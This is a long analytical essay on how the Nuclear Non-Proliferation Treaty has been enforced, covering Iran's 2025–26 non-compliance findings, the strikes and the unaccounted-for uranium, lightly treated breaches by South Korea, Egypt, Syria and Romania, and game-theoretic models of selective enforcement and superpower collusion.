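President Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the deal on 8 May 2018 and restored US sanctions, although the IAEA was still reporting that Iran kept to the main limits. He objected that these limits would expire and that the deal did not cover Iran's missiles or its armed allies abroad. The expiry dates were a weakness, because from 2031 Iran could have built a large enrichment industry without breaking any rule.

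But the exit also punished Iran while it was complying, and a state that is punished whether or not it cheats has little left to lose by cheating.

Iran waited a year before it began to exceed the limits. It was enriching uranium to 20 per cent by January 2021 and to 60 per cent by April. In February 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol, and in June 2022, after criticism from the Board, it removed 27 of the agency's cameras. By June 2025 its stock of enriched uranium had reached nearly ten tonnes, almost fifty times the agreed limit.

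These steps broke the 2015 deal but were not necessarily breaches of the NPT, which sets no ceiling on enrichment. Iran declared the 60 per cent uranium, and inspectors measured it. The material was still alarming because enriching natural uranium to 60 per cent takes well over nine-tenths of the work needed to reach 90 per cent, the usual level for weapons. Iran's only working power reactor, at Bushehr, uses uranium enriched to 4.5 per cent.

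### The June 2025 finding and two wars

The Board's second non-compliance finding concerned much older activities. Inspectors had found traces of uranium at several undeclared sites in Iran and had spent years asking where it came from. On 12 June 2025, the Board found that Iran had failed since 2019 to cooperate fully and promptly with this inquiry. The vote was 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions and Russia and China among those opposed. According to the draft quoted in Asharq Al-Awsat's *IAEA's Board of Governors Finds Iran Isn't Complying with Nuclear Obligations*, the agency's inability to confirm that the programme was peaceful raised questions for the Security Council. The Board did not refer Iran to the Council that day.

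Neither the 2005 finding nor this one accused Iran of building a bomb. In March 2025, the US director of national intelligence had told the Senate that American agencies still believed Iran was not building one.

Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June, the day after the vote. An attack of that size takes far longer than a day to prepare, so the finding cannot have caused it, though it may have helped Israel justify it. On 22 June, American aircraft and missiles hit the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz and the nuclear complex at Isfahan. A ceasefire took effect on 24 June. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA in early July, and the agency withdrew its inspectors from the country.

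Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback on 28 August. On 19 September, a Security Council resolution to keep the sanctions suspended failed without a veto, winning four of the nine votes it needed. The sanctions returned on 27 September, three weeks before the snapback clause would have lapsed. Russia and China called their return invalid, which matters because the Council relies on governments to enforce its sanctions.

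Iran and the agency had meanwhile agreed in Cairo on a way to resume inspections. On 20 November 2025, the Board passed another resolution, telling Iran to comply "fully and without qualification", according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. Iran then declared the Cairo agreement void.

A larger war began on 28 February 2026. The United States and Israel killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and attacked Revolutionary Guard headquarters, air defences, missile sites and airfields, according to Newsday's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reports attacks on nuclear sites as well. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel and at American bases, and tightened its control of the Strait of Hormuz, the outlet for the Gulf's oil. The United States imposed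 a naval blockade.

In June, the two governments announced a memorandum to end the war and start nuclear talks. They soon disagreed about what it meant. Iran's deputy foreign minister said there were no plans to let inspectors in, but two days later Grossi said the memorandum gave them access, according to The Express Tribune's *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says* (2026). The governments' sixty-day deadline for a nuclear deal passed in August without an agreement.

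### One finding and a late referral

Between June 2025 and September 2026, the Board passed four resolutions on Iran. The first was a new finding of non-compliance, the last was a referral, and the other two were neither.

| Date | The Board's decision | For | Against | Abstained | Russia and China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 September 2005 | Found Iran in non-compliance | 22 | 1 | 12 | Abstained |
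| 4 February 2006 | Referred Iran to the Security Council | 27 | 3 | 5 | For |
| 12 June 2025 | Found Iran in non-compliance | 19 | 3 | 11 | Against |
| 20 November 2025 | Demanded information and access | 19 | 3 | 12 | Against |
| 10 June 2026 | Regretted that Iran had not remedied its non-compliance | 21 | 3 | 10 | Against |
| 9 September 2026 | Referred Iran to the Security Council | 23 | 3 | 8 | Against |

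*IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (Arms Control Association, 2026), an article on the referral in the magazine *Arms Control Today*, says instead that the Board found Iran in non-compliance in June 2026, for refusing access to the bombed sites. This is probably a mistake. The June 2026 resolution recalled the finding of June 2025 and expressed regret that Iran had done nothing to correct the problem over the past 12 months, according to *IAEA board passes resolution demanding information on Iran's uranium stocks* (Cakirtekin, 2026). In a statement published by the UK government (2026), the four governments that proposed the resolution also told the Board that it had determined Iran's non-compliance "one year ago".

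The Board made its formal finding before the strikes and based it on the unexplained uranium traces, so Iran can't use the strikes to excuse its failure to explain the traces. Iran later refused to let inspectors into the bombed sites, and in 2026 the Board treated that refusal as part of Iran's continuing failure to comply.

Iran's opponents considered a referral in June 2026 but again postponed it. According to the Associated Press' *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation*, the resolution left open the "timing and content" of a report to the Council, the same phrase the Board had used in 2005. The referral came fifteen months after the finding, compared with about four months in the earlier case.

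Only 34 of the Board's 35 members took part in the vote on 9 September 2026, because the other was barred while it owed the IAEA money (*За първи път от 20 години МААЕ докладва Иран на ООН*, in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa). Russia, China and Niger voted against. Russia and China, which had helped send Iran's case to the Security Council in 2006, claimed in a joint statement with Iran that the new referral had no legal basis. The claim is hard to accept, because the IAEA's Statute requires the Board to report non-compliance to the Council. But Russia and China can each veto new sanctions, so the Arms Control Association thinks the Council is unlikely to act.

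### What the inspectors no longer know

Once inspectors have measured a store of uranium, they fix seals that nobody can open without leaving a trace, or point a camera at the store, so that they do not have to weigh every container again on each visit. If the seals are intact and the recording has no gaps when they return, they can still rely on the earlier measurement. The agency calls this unbroken record "continuity of knowledge". If the record breaks, inspectors have to find and measure the material again, and even then they may not learn what happened to anything that is missing.

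The IAEA's last estimate was that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent on the eve of the June 2025 strikes. This would contain about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Grossi has said it could be enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. Inspectors should normally check such material every month, but by mid-November 2026 they had not checked it for seventeen months.

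If Iran let the inspectors back in and they recovered 400 kilograms of the uranium, the missing 40.9 kilograms would contain about 24.5 kilograms of uranium-235, just under one significant quantity. Iran might say that the bombing had scattered or buried it. This might be true, but it would also be a very good excuse for a state that wanted to hide enough uranium for one bomb. The inspectors would have to search the rubble for traces and compare what they found with Iran's records, and they might never settle the question.

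JNS's *IAEA board passes resolution demanding Iran nuclear reporting* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the agency could not say how much enriched uranium of any kind Iran had, what it consisted of, where it was, or whether Iran had stopped enriching. The agency had lost track of Iran's centrifuge production in 2021, when Iran ended the special monitoring of its workshops. Iran could therefore have spare centrifuges that the agency has never counted, and since part of its uranium is already enriched to 60 per cent, a small plant would be enough to bring that part to weapons grade.

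Iran may have such a plant at Isfahan. It told the agency about a new enrichment plant there on 12 June 2025, the day of the finding, but inspectors had to cancel a visit planned for the next day when the bombing started. Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes a confidential report from November 2026 in which the agency admitted it did not know the plant's exact location or whether it contained nuclear material. Diplomats believe the plant is in a tunnel complex that the United States and Israel bombed.

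Inspectors have had some access to Iran. They have periodically visited undamaged sites and were at Bushehr on 12–15 September 2026. But this was the agency's only inspection in Iran that quarter, and Bushehr was never the main concern.

### Can anyone inspect a site under threat of attack?

Iran says it wants to resume inspections but cannot do so under attack. Its ambassador to the IAEA, Reza Najafi, told the Board in September 2026 that safe access to the bombed sites was "materially impossible". In November, Iran told the agency that talks about monitoring could not go ahead while the American president was publicly threatening to attack its nuclear sites again.

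The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". In a joint statement to the Board on 19 November, they cited Grossi's view that there was "no current technical reason" to keep inspectors out and said inspectors had long been ready to return (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*).

Iran's other conditions weaken its safety argument. Its president, Masoud Pezeshkian, said in September that Iran would accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement. On 29 November, the head of its nuclear agency, Mohammad Eslami, said the IAEA could not demand inspections of bombed sites until it condemned the attacks, according to Republic World's *Iran Sets Condition For IAEA Nuclear Inspections* (2026). Iran has also linked access to sanctions relief. Meeting these conditions would not make a damaged tunnel safer to enter, so Iran is evidently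 also using access to bargain.

But the Western reply does not address Iran's best argument, which is that an honest declaration would reveal where the uranium is. One of the governments demanding that declaration has bombed Iran twice and threatens to do so again. The United States has also offered up to $20 million for information about the nuclear programme. Even if inspectors keep every secret, their arrival at a site could show that something important is there. The IAEA has suggested "technical and gradual measures", which might begin with something less sensitive than the uranium's location. However, the agency cannot promise that nobody will attack a site after its inspectors have visited.

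### Will Iran leave the treaty?

Iranian politicians have threatened to leave the NPT many times, but in 2026 they began to discuss it more seriously. On 20 September, Iran's state broadcaster Press TV reported in *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026) that members of parliament had submitted a withdrawal bill. In *نباید در دام ساخت بمب اتمی بیفتیم/ خطر جنگ دوباره جدی است*, former Iranian diplomat Hossein Mousavian writes that a member of the parliament's national security committee said in October that ten such bills were under review. He also writes that one member called for nuclear weapons tests as soon as possible, and that 32 former officials demanded an immediate exit.

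On 12 November, the Assembly of Experts, the body of clerics that chooses the supreme leader, said Iran had an "unavoidable" need to examine withdrawing from the treaty and to revise its defence doctrine. The Tehran Times' *Assembly of Experts calls revision of Iran's defense doctrine an inevitable necessity* reports that the assembly also wanted Iran to establish "the necessary deterrence capabilities". The statement did not mention a bomb and left the matter to the guidance of the new supreme leader, Mojtaba Khamenei.

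The leadership was divided. Pezeshkian and a former president, Hassan Rouhani, still supported a peaceful nuclear policy, according to the New York Times, as cited in *Совет экспертов Ирана заявил о рассмотрении выхода из Договора о нераспространении* by the Russian news site The Insider. Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, confirmed that the leadership was discussing whether to keep its pre-war doctrine if another war broke out, but said it had made no new decision.

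On 23 November, foreign ministry spokesman Esmaeil Baghaei said that nobody had told the ministry of a decision to withdraw and that Iran remained a party, according to *Iran has yet to communicate its decision regarding NPT membership to MFA* by TASS, a Russian state news agency. TASS also quoted the chairman of the parliament's national security committee as saying that parliament would pass a bill quickly once the state had decided. The bills are therefore a sign of pressure on the leadership, which will make the decision.

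No decision followed in the next week. On 1 December, the speaker of parliament, Mohammad Baqer Qalibaf, described the situation with the United States as "neither war nor peace" and threatened action if the naval blockade continued, according to Global Times' *Iran to take action if US refrains from ending blockade, accepting conditions* (2026). His reported demands were about the blockade and Iran's terms for talks, and he did not announce a withdrawal.

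Supporters of withdrawal argue that membership did not protect Iran. *Is Iran Planning to Withdraw From the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty?*, published by AGSI, a Washington institute that studies the Gulf, quotes Rezaei as saying that belonging to the treaty and the IAEA "does nothing to prevent a U.S. attack". The NPT contains no guarantee against attack, but a state that accepts inspections expects them to make an attack harder to justify.

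Mousavian agrees that other governments have treated Iran unfairly but argues that it should stay in the treaty. If it left and decided to build a bomb, it would be more exposed to attack until it had a weapon that could deter one. It would also lose legal and diplomatic support. Russia has already said that it has no interest in an Iranian withdrawal, according to Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Багаи*.

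Mousavian's argument is the stronger one. If Iran gave notice of withdrawal, other governments would probably conclude that it meant to build a bomb, and they would have three months to act. Iran would also gain little freedom by leaving, because it already keeps inspectors away from the sites that matter. The threat to leave is useful in negotiations, but Iran could use it only once. AGSI asks whether the talk of withdrawal is only a tactic, and points to a new book in which Mousavian says Iran's leaders have for years considered leaving. The talk could be both a tactic and sincere, and another attack might persuade Iran's leaders that they had nothing left to lose by leaving.

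### Did force enforce the treaty?

The strikes of June 2025 destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating. Two decades of resolutions and sanctions had never done that, and the 2015 deal had only limited the plants. By September 2026, the Security Council could not be expected to act. Someone who thought Iran was about to build a bomb could reasonably argue that only force would have stopped it in time.

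But it is difficult to call the strikes enforcement of the NPT. The Board did not ask for them and the Security Council did not authorise them. The treaty does not allow one member to bomb another for refusing to explain traces of uranium. In 2026, the United States and Israel also killed Iran's leader and attacked its conventional forces, so they were pursuing more than compliance with safeguards.

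The strikes also deprived inspectors of knowledge that any later enforcement would depend on. On 12 June 2025, they knew how much uranium enriched to 60 per cent Iran had declared, and they could visit it. In the deterrence formula, force raises the penalty but may reduce the chance of detection. Suppose that bombing doubles the yearly loss to a cheater from 1 to 2, while the inspectors' departure cuts the chance of detection from 0.5 to 0.2. The largest gain that the penalty can deter then falls from 4.5 to 3.6, so deterrence is weaker despite the heavier penalty.

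These numbers are invented. Spies can partly replace inspectors, and Israel's choice of targets in both wars suggests that it knows a great deal about Iran. But the United States and its allies relied on their own intelligence about Iraq in 2003 and were badly wrong.

Iraq also offers a more hopeful comparison, because inspectors there dismantled what the 1991 bombing had missed. But the ceasefire terms required Iraq to admit them, and Iran has accepted no such terms. The memorandum of June 2026 might have served the same purpose, but the two sides could not agree on whether it gave inspectors access.

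The Arms Control Association's *Country Resources* calls the 2026 war a disaster that failed to advance American goals, including non-proliferation. The association campaigns for negotiated arms control, so its conclusion is unsurprising, but the evidence so far supports it on inspections. The attacks set back Iran's ability to enrich uranium by an unknown amount. They also left enough uranium for about ten bombs unaccounted for, and Iran's leaders now openly discuss whether they need a bomb. If inspectors return and find nearly all of the uranium, the strikes will look more successful than they do now.

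## Breaches that drew little or no punishment

Iran's early breaches were mostly failures to report nuclear work. Romania, Egypt, Syria and South Korea also failed to report nuclear work, but the Security Council did not punish any of them for it.

### Romania, Egypt and Syria

Romania's communist ruler, Nicolae Ceaușescu, was overthrown in December 1989. In 1992 the new government told the IAEA that Romanian scientists had secretly separated about 100 milligrams of plutonium in 1985, and it invited inspectors to check. The IAEA's Board found Romania in non-compliance, but any penalty would have fallen on the government that had disclosed the breach. The Board reported the finding to the Security Council for information only, as it later did with Libya.

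The agency's staff noticed that Egyptian nuclear scientists had published papers about work their country had never declared. In February 2005, the Director General told the Board that Egypt had failed to report 67 kilograms of an imported uranium compound, some uranium metal, and experiments irradiating small samples of uranium and thorium. Egypt blamed confusion about its obligations and corrected its reports. The agency called the failures "a matter of concern" but had no evidence of a weapons programme. The Board made no finding of non-compliance, and its chair merely summed up the discussion.

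Syria's breach was far more serious. In September 2007, Israeli aircraft destroyed a building near Dair Alzour, in eastern Syria. The following April, the United States published intelligence that it had been a nearly finished reactor, built with North Korean help. Syria cleared away the ruins and put up a new building before letting inspectors visit in June 2008. The inspectors found particles of processed uranium. Syria then refused to let them return or see three other sites that might have been connected with the reactor.

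In May 2011, the agency concluded that the building had very likely been a reactor that Syria should have declared. On 9 June, the Board found Syria in non-compliance and referred it to the Security Council, by 17 votes to 6 with 11 abstentions. Russia and China voted against, and Russia argued that a building that no longer existed could not threaten international peace. The Council discussed the case in July but took no action.

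Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, lost power in December 2024, and the new government agreed to give inspectors access. In September 2025, the agency reported that samples from one of the three places contained many particles of processed natural uranium. The government said it had no information that could explain the particles. Grossi hoped that further inspections would allow the agency to close the case.

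### South Korea and the charge of double standards

On 23 August 2004, South Korea told the IAEA that scientists at its atomic research institute had used lasers to enrich uranium in 2000. The agency's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004) records that they produced about 200 milligrams, enriched to 10 per cent on average and 77 per cent at most. South Korea had also made 154 kilograms of undeclared uranium metal in the 1980s and separated plutonium in a 1982 experiment. The fuel used in that experiment contained about 0.7 grams of plutonium, less than a ten-thousandth of a significant quantity, and the enriched uranium came to less than a millionth of one. South Korea said the scientists had acted without the government's knowledge.

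Before the Board met that November, a Western diplomat said the United States might push for a referral, which could set a precedent for Iran, according to The Vindicator's *South Korea produced uranium*. South Korea lobbied hard against a referral. Dawn's *Seoul urges UN not to report it to council* quotes diplomats who thought a referral would make South Korea "lose face", especially since the Board had referred North Korea the year before. North Korea was already citing the experiments as a reason to delay talks on its own programme.

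On 26 November, the Board concluded that South Korea's failure to report the work was a matter of "serious concern" (IAEA, 2004). It also noted that the quantities were not significant, that nothing suggested the experiments had continued, and that South Korea was cooperating. The Board did not find South Korea in non-compliance or refer the case to the Security Council.

Global Issues' *The Week the IAEA Applied a Nuclear Double Standard* (2009) says South Korea got a free pass. South Korea and Iran had both enriched uranium with lasers, separated a little plutonium and misled inspectors. The article quotes David Albright, an American nuclear analyst, who inferred from South Korea's nearly bomb-grade uranium that somebody there wanted the ability to make weapons.

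Iran had secretly imported almost two tonnes of uranium and was building an enrichment plant for thousands of centrifuges, while South Korea had carried out laboratory experiments and dismantled the equipment. Defenders of the decision can cite this difference in scale, which is a good reason to punish Iran more severely. But the IAEA's definition of non-compliance has no minimum amount, so scale is a poor reason to make no finding against South Korea.

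South Korea had also concealed its work from inspectors. They detected traces of plutonium in 1997 and asked about them in 1999, but South Korea did not admit to the experiment until March 2004. It had reported the irradiated fuel as an unirradiated assembly that it had thrown away. It refused to let inspectors visit its laser centre in December 2002 and again in April 2003. When it did let them in, it would not allow them to take samples, and it still claimed that the laser work involved no nuclear material. It dropped this claim only in its first declaration under the Additional Protocol, which had come into force in February 2004.

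After August 2004, South Korea gave the agency prompt access to its scientists, laboratories and materials. This cooperation is the best argument for leniency. But Iran was also cooperating to some extent, and the Board found it in non-compliance only after that cooperation broke down in 2005. The Board therefore treated the two states more alike in 2004 than the charge of double standards implies. However, it also used the finding against Iran to apply pressure, although under the Statute a finding is a record of what a state has done.

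Sparing South Korea from sanctions was reasonable, but the Board should have found it in non-compliance. Eight months earlier, the Board had found Libya in non-compliance without asking the Security Council to penalize it. It could have done the same with South Korea, and Iran would then have had less reason to complain.

### Why an enforcer might hide a breach

Sometimes a powerful state knows about a breach and keeps it secret. Carnegie and Carson argue in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* (2018) that the United States has done this to protect the rules against nuclear proliferation, because publicity can encourage further breaches. A neighbour that learns of a secret bomb programme may want its own bomb for protection. States further away may conclude that cheating is more common than they thought and would damage their reputations less.

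The model has three states: a possible cheater, an enforcer that can see the cheater's actions, and a neighbour that cannot. If the cheater breaks the rules, the enforcer can publish the evidence or hide it for a slightly lower payoff. Once exposed, the cheater either stops or carries on and is punished. The neighbour then decides whether to break the rules too.

Let *w* be the value the neighbour places on each state's compliance, including its own. Let *b* be its benefit from having a bomb, and *d* the extra security it gains from a bomb if the cheater has one as well. If the cheater complies, the neighbour gets 2*w* by complying and *w* + *b* by breaking the rules. If the cheater is known to have a bomb, the neighbour gets *w* by complying and *b* + *d* by arming. It will therefore follow a known cheater, but not cheat first, when

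*b* < *w* < *b* + *d*.

If the enforcer stays silent, the neighbour has to guess whether the other state has cheated. If it puts the probability at *k*, it will comply as long as *w* is greater than *b* + *kd*. With invented values of 5 for *w*, 3 for *b* and 4 for *d*, it will comply if *k* is below one half. Publicity would raise *k* to 1, and the neighbour would arm.

The enforcer therefore hides a breach if exposure would not make the cheater stop and the neighbour will comply as long as it doesn't learn of the breach. Otherwise the enforcer publishes what it knows. In Carnegie and Carson's appendix, hiding a breach achieves nothing when other states can work out that it happened.

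They tested this on 13 nuclear programmes, using declassified American documents to establish what officials expected and did. "Publicising" a breach could mean making a public accusation, authorising a leak or privately warning other governments.

| What American officials expected | The state would probably back down | The state probably would not back down |
|---|---|---|
| **Low risk that others would follow** | Publicised: Algeria, Libya | Publicised: Argentina, Brazil |
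| **High risk that others would follow** | Publicised: North Korea, Taiwan, South Korea, Iraq after 1990 | Hidden: Israel, India, Pakistan, South Africa, Iraq before 1990 |

All 13 cases fit the prediction, although Carnegie and Carson accept that the United States had other reasons to protect Pakistan. They left out Romania because it had declared its programme, Syria because the United States knew no more than other states did, and Iran because its case was still open.

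Israel provides the most direct evidence. By 1969, American officials had concluded that it had a nuclear weapon and would not give it up. They feared that Arab states would seek their own bombs or Soviet protection, and that countries elsewhere would refuse to join the NPT. Henry Kissinger, President Richard Nixon's adviser, wrote that summer that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself". In September, Nixon and Israel's prime minister, Golda Meir, agreed to keep the weapon secret. The *New York Times* reported the programme the next year, but officials hoped that enough doubt would remain to restrain other states.

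One rival explanation is that the United States protected its friends, but Carnegie and Carson reply that India and Iraq were not American allies. Their reply is less convincing for Iraq, which the United States supported in its war against Iran in the 1980s. The United States may instead have wanted to avoid the embarrassment of failing to stop a programme, but it publicised the Brazilian and Argentine programmes without expecting to stop them.

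The study is better evidence of what American officials feared than of what publicity does. The United States exposed North Korea's programme because it expected North Korea to back down. North Korea instead built a bomb in full view of its neighbours, yet South Korea and Japan did not build their own. Their alliances with the United States may explain this, but a public, unpunished breach does not always spread. The model also assumes that *w* stays the same however many states cheat, so it leaves out the loss of confidence among distant states. The evidence for that loss comes only from the documents.

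Secrecy also has a drawback: if states know that the enforcer sometimes hides breaches, its silence reassures them less. In the example above, a neighbour that came to think *k* was more than one half would arm even if nobody had cheated. Of the five programmes the United States hid, only Iraq's broke the NPT, because the other four states were outside the treaty at the time. Hiding Iraq's breach did great harm, because the inspectors there could have used the information. Carnegie and Carson suggest that the discovery of Iraq's programme helped persuade governments to give the IAEA stronger powers, which have probably made breaches harder to hide.

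Peh and Park (2026), in *The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime*, see exposing violations as the main contribution of the NPT and the IAEA. Neither can punish a state, but they can produce evidence that other governments trust enough to act on. Peh and Park argue that this happened with North Korea, although UN sanctions came only after its first nuclear test.

### Which cheaters get punished

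In *Selective Enforcement and Revealed Preferences in International Security Organizations*, Kaplow examined which states other governments try to punish for seeking nuclear weapons. He used about 30,000 yearly observations, from 1957 to 2001, of pairs of states in which one had a nuclear weapons programme or arsenal and the other might have acted against it. In 0.6 per cent of them, the second state threatened or imposed sanctions to deny the first strategic materials. In 0.1 per cent, it attacked the first state's nuclear plants or considered doing so.

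Kaplow then looked at how many of 22 nuclear agreements each target had joined, as a share of those open to it. In his first model, the odds of sanctions were about a quarter as high for a state that had joined all the agreements open to it as for one that had joined none, other things being equal. NPT membership raised the odds about fourfold, so the two effects roughly cancel out for a state that has joined them all. An NPT member that has joined only a quarter of the agreements open to it faces about three times the odds of a state that has joined none.

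He also built a score that gives more weight to the agreements that reveal most about a state's attitude to proliferation. Among pairs of states with a real risk of conflict over a nuclear programme, he compared targets one standard deviation above the average score with targets one standard deviation below it. The higher-scoring targets were about 9 percentage points less likely to face sanctions and about 10 points less likely to have the other state consider attacking them. His later book chapter, *Enforcement* (2022), also concludes that violators with more memberships are less likely to face costly punishment.

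Kaplow attributes this to governments taking wide membership as a sign that a state will respond to diplomacy and would be less dangerous with a bomb. States were also less likely to sanction friendly countries, those that voted as they did in the UN General Assembly, but the effect of membership remained after he allowed for this. He found no clear effect on attacks that actually took place, probably because there were so few.

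His data end before the South Korean, Egyptian and Syrian cases and cover weapons programmes, not reporting failures, so they can't settle the dispute over double standards. South Korea fits his explanation because it had just brought the Additional Protocol into force. Egypt fits less well because it had refused the protocol and still was not found in non-compliance. The small amounts of material and Egypt's good relations with the United States explain its treatment better.

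### Survival without consistent punishment

These cases weaken the claim that the NPT survived because its members punished cheaters. The Security Council punished none of the four states, yet no other member left the treaty in response. If members stayed only because they saw every cheater punished, at least some should have reconsidered their membership.

But three of the breaches were small and had ended by the time they were discovered, so other states had little to fear. Syria's was large, but Israel had already destroyed the reactor. The four cases are therefore weak evidence of what would happen if everybody knew of a large, continuing breach and nobody tried to stop it, and North Korea before 2006 is a closer test.

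Selective enforcement also weakens deterrence for some states more than others. In the earlier formula, a detected cheater always suffers the penalty. If a state with powerful friends thinks it has only a one-in-three chance of being punished after detection, the largest gain from cheating that the penalty can outweigh falls from 4.5 to 1.5. A powerful friend can make up for this by applying pressure in private, as the United States did over South Korea's weapons programme in the 1970s.

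Punishing every breach equally would probably have been worse than leaving some unpunished. Reporting failures are common enough that automatic sanctions would have punished many members that had no interest in a bomb, and some of them might have left the treaty.

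## How a few powerful states punished cheaters

Enforcement of the NPT was selective partly because so few states enforced it. The United States took part in most of the serious penalties, through the Security Council or outside it. Other powerful governments mostly decided whether to help, stand aside or obstruct. This small group bears most of the burden of punishing breaches.

| Case | Who detected it | Who punished it, and how | Cost to the punishers | Result |
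|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea and Taiwan, 1970s | American officials; IAEA inspectors in Taiwan | United States: threats to withdraw fuel and aid | Very little, because both gave way | Both stopped |
| Iraq, 1991 | IAEA inspectors, after a war | Security Council: trade embargo and compulsory disarmament | Lost trade, and a war fought over Kuwait | Iraq lost its nuclear programme |
| North Korea, 1992 onwards | IAEA inspectors | Security Council: sanctions from 2006 | Little for the United States; lost trade for China | Dozens of warheads |
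| Libya, 2003 | American and British intelligence | United States: sanctions that also concerned terrorism | Lost oil business | Libya gave up its programme |
| Syria, 2007 | Israeli and American intelligence | Israel: one air strike | The risk of a war, which did not follow | Israel destroyed the reactor |
| Iran, 2002–15 | An exile group, then IAEA inspectors | Security Council, United States and EU: sanctions | The EU gave up Iranian oil | The 2015 deal limited enrichment |
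| Iran, 2025–26 | IAEA inspectors | United States and Israel: bombing; UN sanctions also returned | Attacks on Israel and American bases; disruption in the Strait of Hormuz | Badly damaged plants and missing uranium |
| Romania, Egypt, and South Korea in 2004 | The states themselves or IAEA staff | Nobody | None | The states corrected their reports |

In all these cases, the punishers knew which state to blame, though inspectors sometimes could not say how much material it had hidden. The penalties were also targeted at the cheating state. They often hurt people who had no part in the breach, especially in Iraq, but the other members did not retaliate by breaking their own promises.

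No member is known to have built a bomb in response to another member's breach. Iran comes closest. It bought its first centrifuge designs during its war with Iraq in the 1980s and may have feared an Iraqi bomb. But Iraq's programme was still secret then, and Iran was not known to have a bomb by late 2026.

Kaplow (2014) used data on violations of the non-proliferation rules and found strong evidence that an institution's past record affects later compliance. Compliance could therefore decline even if no state leaves the treaty or tries to rewrite it, and that damage would be less visible.

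### Why two rivals enforced the same treaty

The United States and the Soviet Union were enemies when they wrote the NPT, and each had some reason to arm its own friends. *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Coe and Vaynman, 2015) uses a game-theoretic model to explain why the two states cooperated instead.

A superpower gains if its allies have nuclear weapons and its rival's allies do not. But if it arms its allies, its rival can do the same, and neither gains much. Both also lose influence over their allies, because an ally with its own bomb needs less protection. Coe and Vaynman argue that the superpowers learned this from France and China, which became harder to manage as they acquired nuclear weapons.

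Neither superpower would hold back alone, because the other could take advantage by arming more friends or helping the states the first was trying to coerce, so they had to collude. Coe and Vaynman chose that word because the superpowers reached their understanding in private and at other states' expense, and sometimes disguised it.

The superpowers had the means to coerce only a few states. In the model, most states prefer having no bomb to living in a world full of nuclear states, so they comply voluntarily, partly because they expect the superpowers to stop the few that want a bomb regardless. Coercing those few therefore helps keep the majority willing to comply, which keeps the number of states that must be coerced small enough for the superpowers to manage.

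As an invented example, suppose a superpower gains 3 by arming its friends while its rival holds back, and the rival loses 4. If both arm their friends, each loses 2. If they collude and neither does, each loses only 0.1 for every state it has to coerce. With five such states, each superpower loses 0.5, so collusion is clearly better than letting everybody arm. With twenty, each loses 2, so collusion is no better, and with a hundred it is far worse.

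Each superpower could still gain in the short run by breaking the understanding. But they had in effect reduced a problem among more than a hundred states to one between two. They expected to deal with each other for decades, and each could often tell whom the other was helping. According to Axelrod and Keohane, reciprocity works best under these conditions.

The treaty negotiations support this account. Gibbons and Herzog (2022), in *Durable institution under fire?*, describe how American and Soviet delegates drafted the text in private and regularly rejected proposals from non-aligned countries. A Brazilian diplomat later said that "there were no negotiations" at the conference. The Soviet Union later pressed its allies to join, and pushed Egypt to sign in 1968 and North Korea to accede in 1985.

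Coe and Vaynman also compiled data on how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join the NPT or comply with it. Coe recalls in a roundtable (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019) that they found the United States opposed any state getting the bomb after the mid-1960s, even states it only suspected of being interested. A committee advising President Lyndon Johnson had already recognised that American efforts would need Soviet help to succeed.

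Historians have questioned why the superpowers colluded more than whether they did. In *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux and Macdonald, 2017), Leopoldo Nuti doubts that trouble with France and China was decisive. He thinks the main cause was that Soviet weapons could now reach the United States, so both superpowers needed to stabilise Europe. The Soviet Union mainly wanted to keep the bomb from West Germany.

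Nuti also objects that the superpowers did not always collude. When India tested a nuclear device in 1974, the Soviet Union did not criticise it, because West Germany had by then accepted the NPT and a nuclear India might help balance China. Another reviewer, Elisabeth Roehrlich, asks how the theory accounts for earlier cooperation, such as the creation of the IAEA in the 1950s.

The political scientist Nicholas Miller suggests a different American motive in *Nuclear Dominoes, US Nonproliferation Policy, and the NPT* (2015). He argues that China's first test, in 1964, made American officials fear that each new nuclear state would lead to others. In 1961, a State Department memo had recommended helping India test a bomb before China did. Coe replies that American policy began to change under President John F. Kennedy, before the Chinese test. He also doubts that the domino effect was very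 strong, since the United States stopped most states from following China and India.

These disagreements lead to different predictions about how long the cooperation will last. If Coe and Vaynman are right, the superpowers' shared dislike of unruly nuclear allies should keep them cooperating even when they are hostile to each other. Nuti believes they can put non-proliferation first only when nothing more urgent is at stake. Soviet pressure on North Korea in 1985, during the Cold War, fits Coe and Vaynman's account, while Russia's purchase of North Korean shells fits Nuti's.

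### A treaty for most states and private deals for others

The superpowers also used rewards. Verdier (2008), in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, asks why they combined a single treaty with private deals and sanctions. A treaty avoids separate negotiations with each state, but terms generous enough for the most reluctant state would give the others more than they need.

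His model starts with two states in a local arms race. Let *z* be the strength of their rivalry and *c* the cost of building nuclear weapons. If neither arms, both get 0. If one arms alone, it gets *z* − *c* and its rival gets −*z*. If both arm, each gets −*c*. The nuclear powers offer each state a reward *a* for giving up the bomb and threaten a penalty *d* if it refuses. Whatever its rival does, a state will accept the offer and comply, as long as

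*a* + *d* ≥ *z* − *c*.

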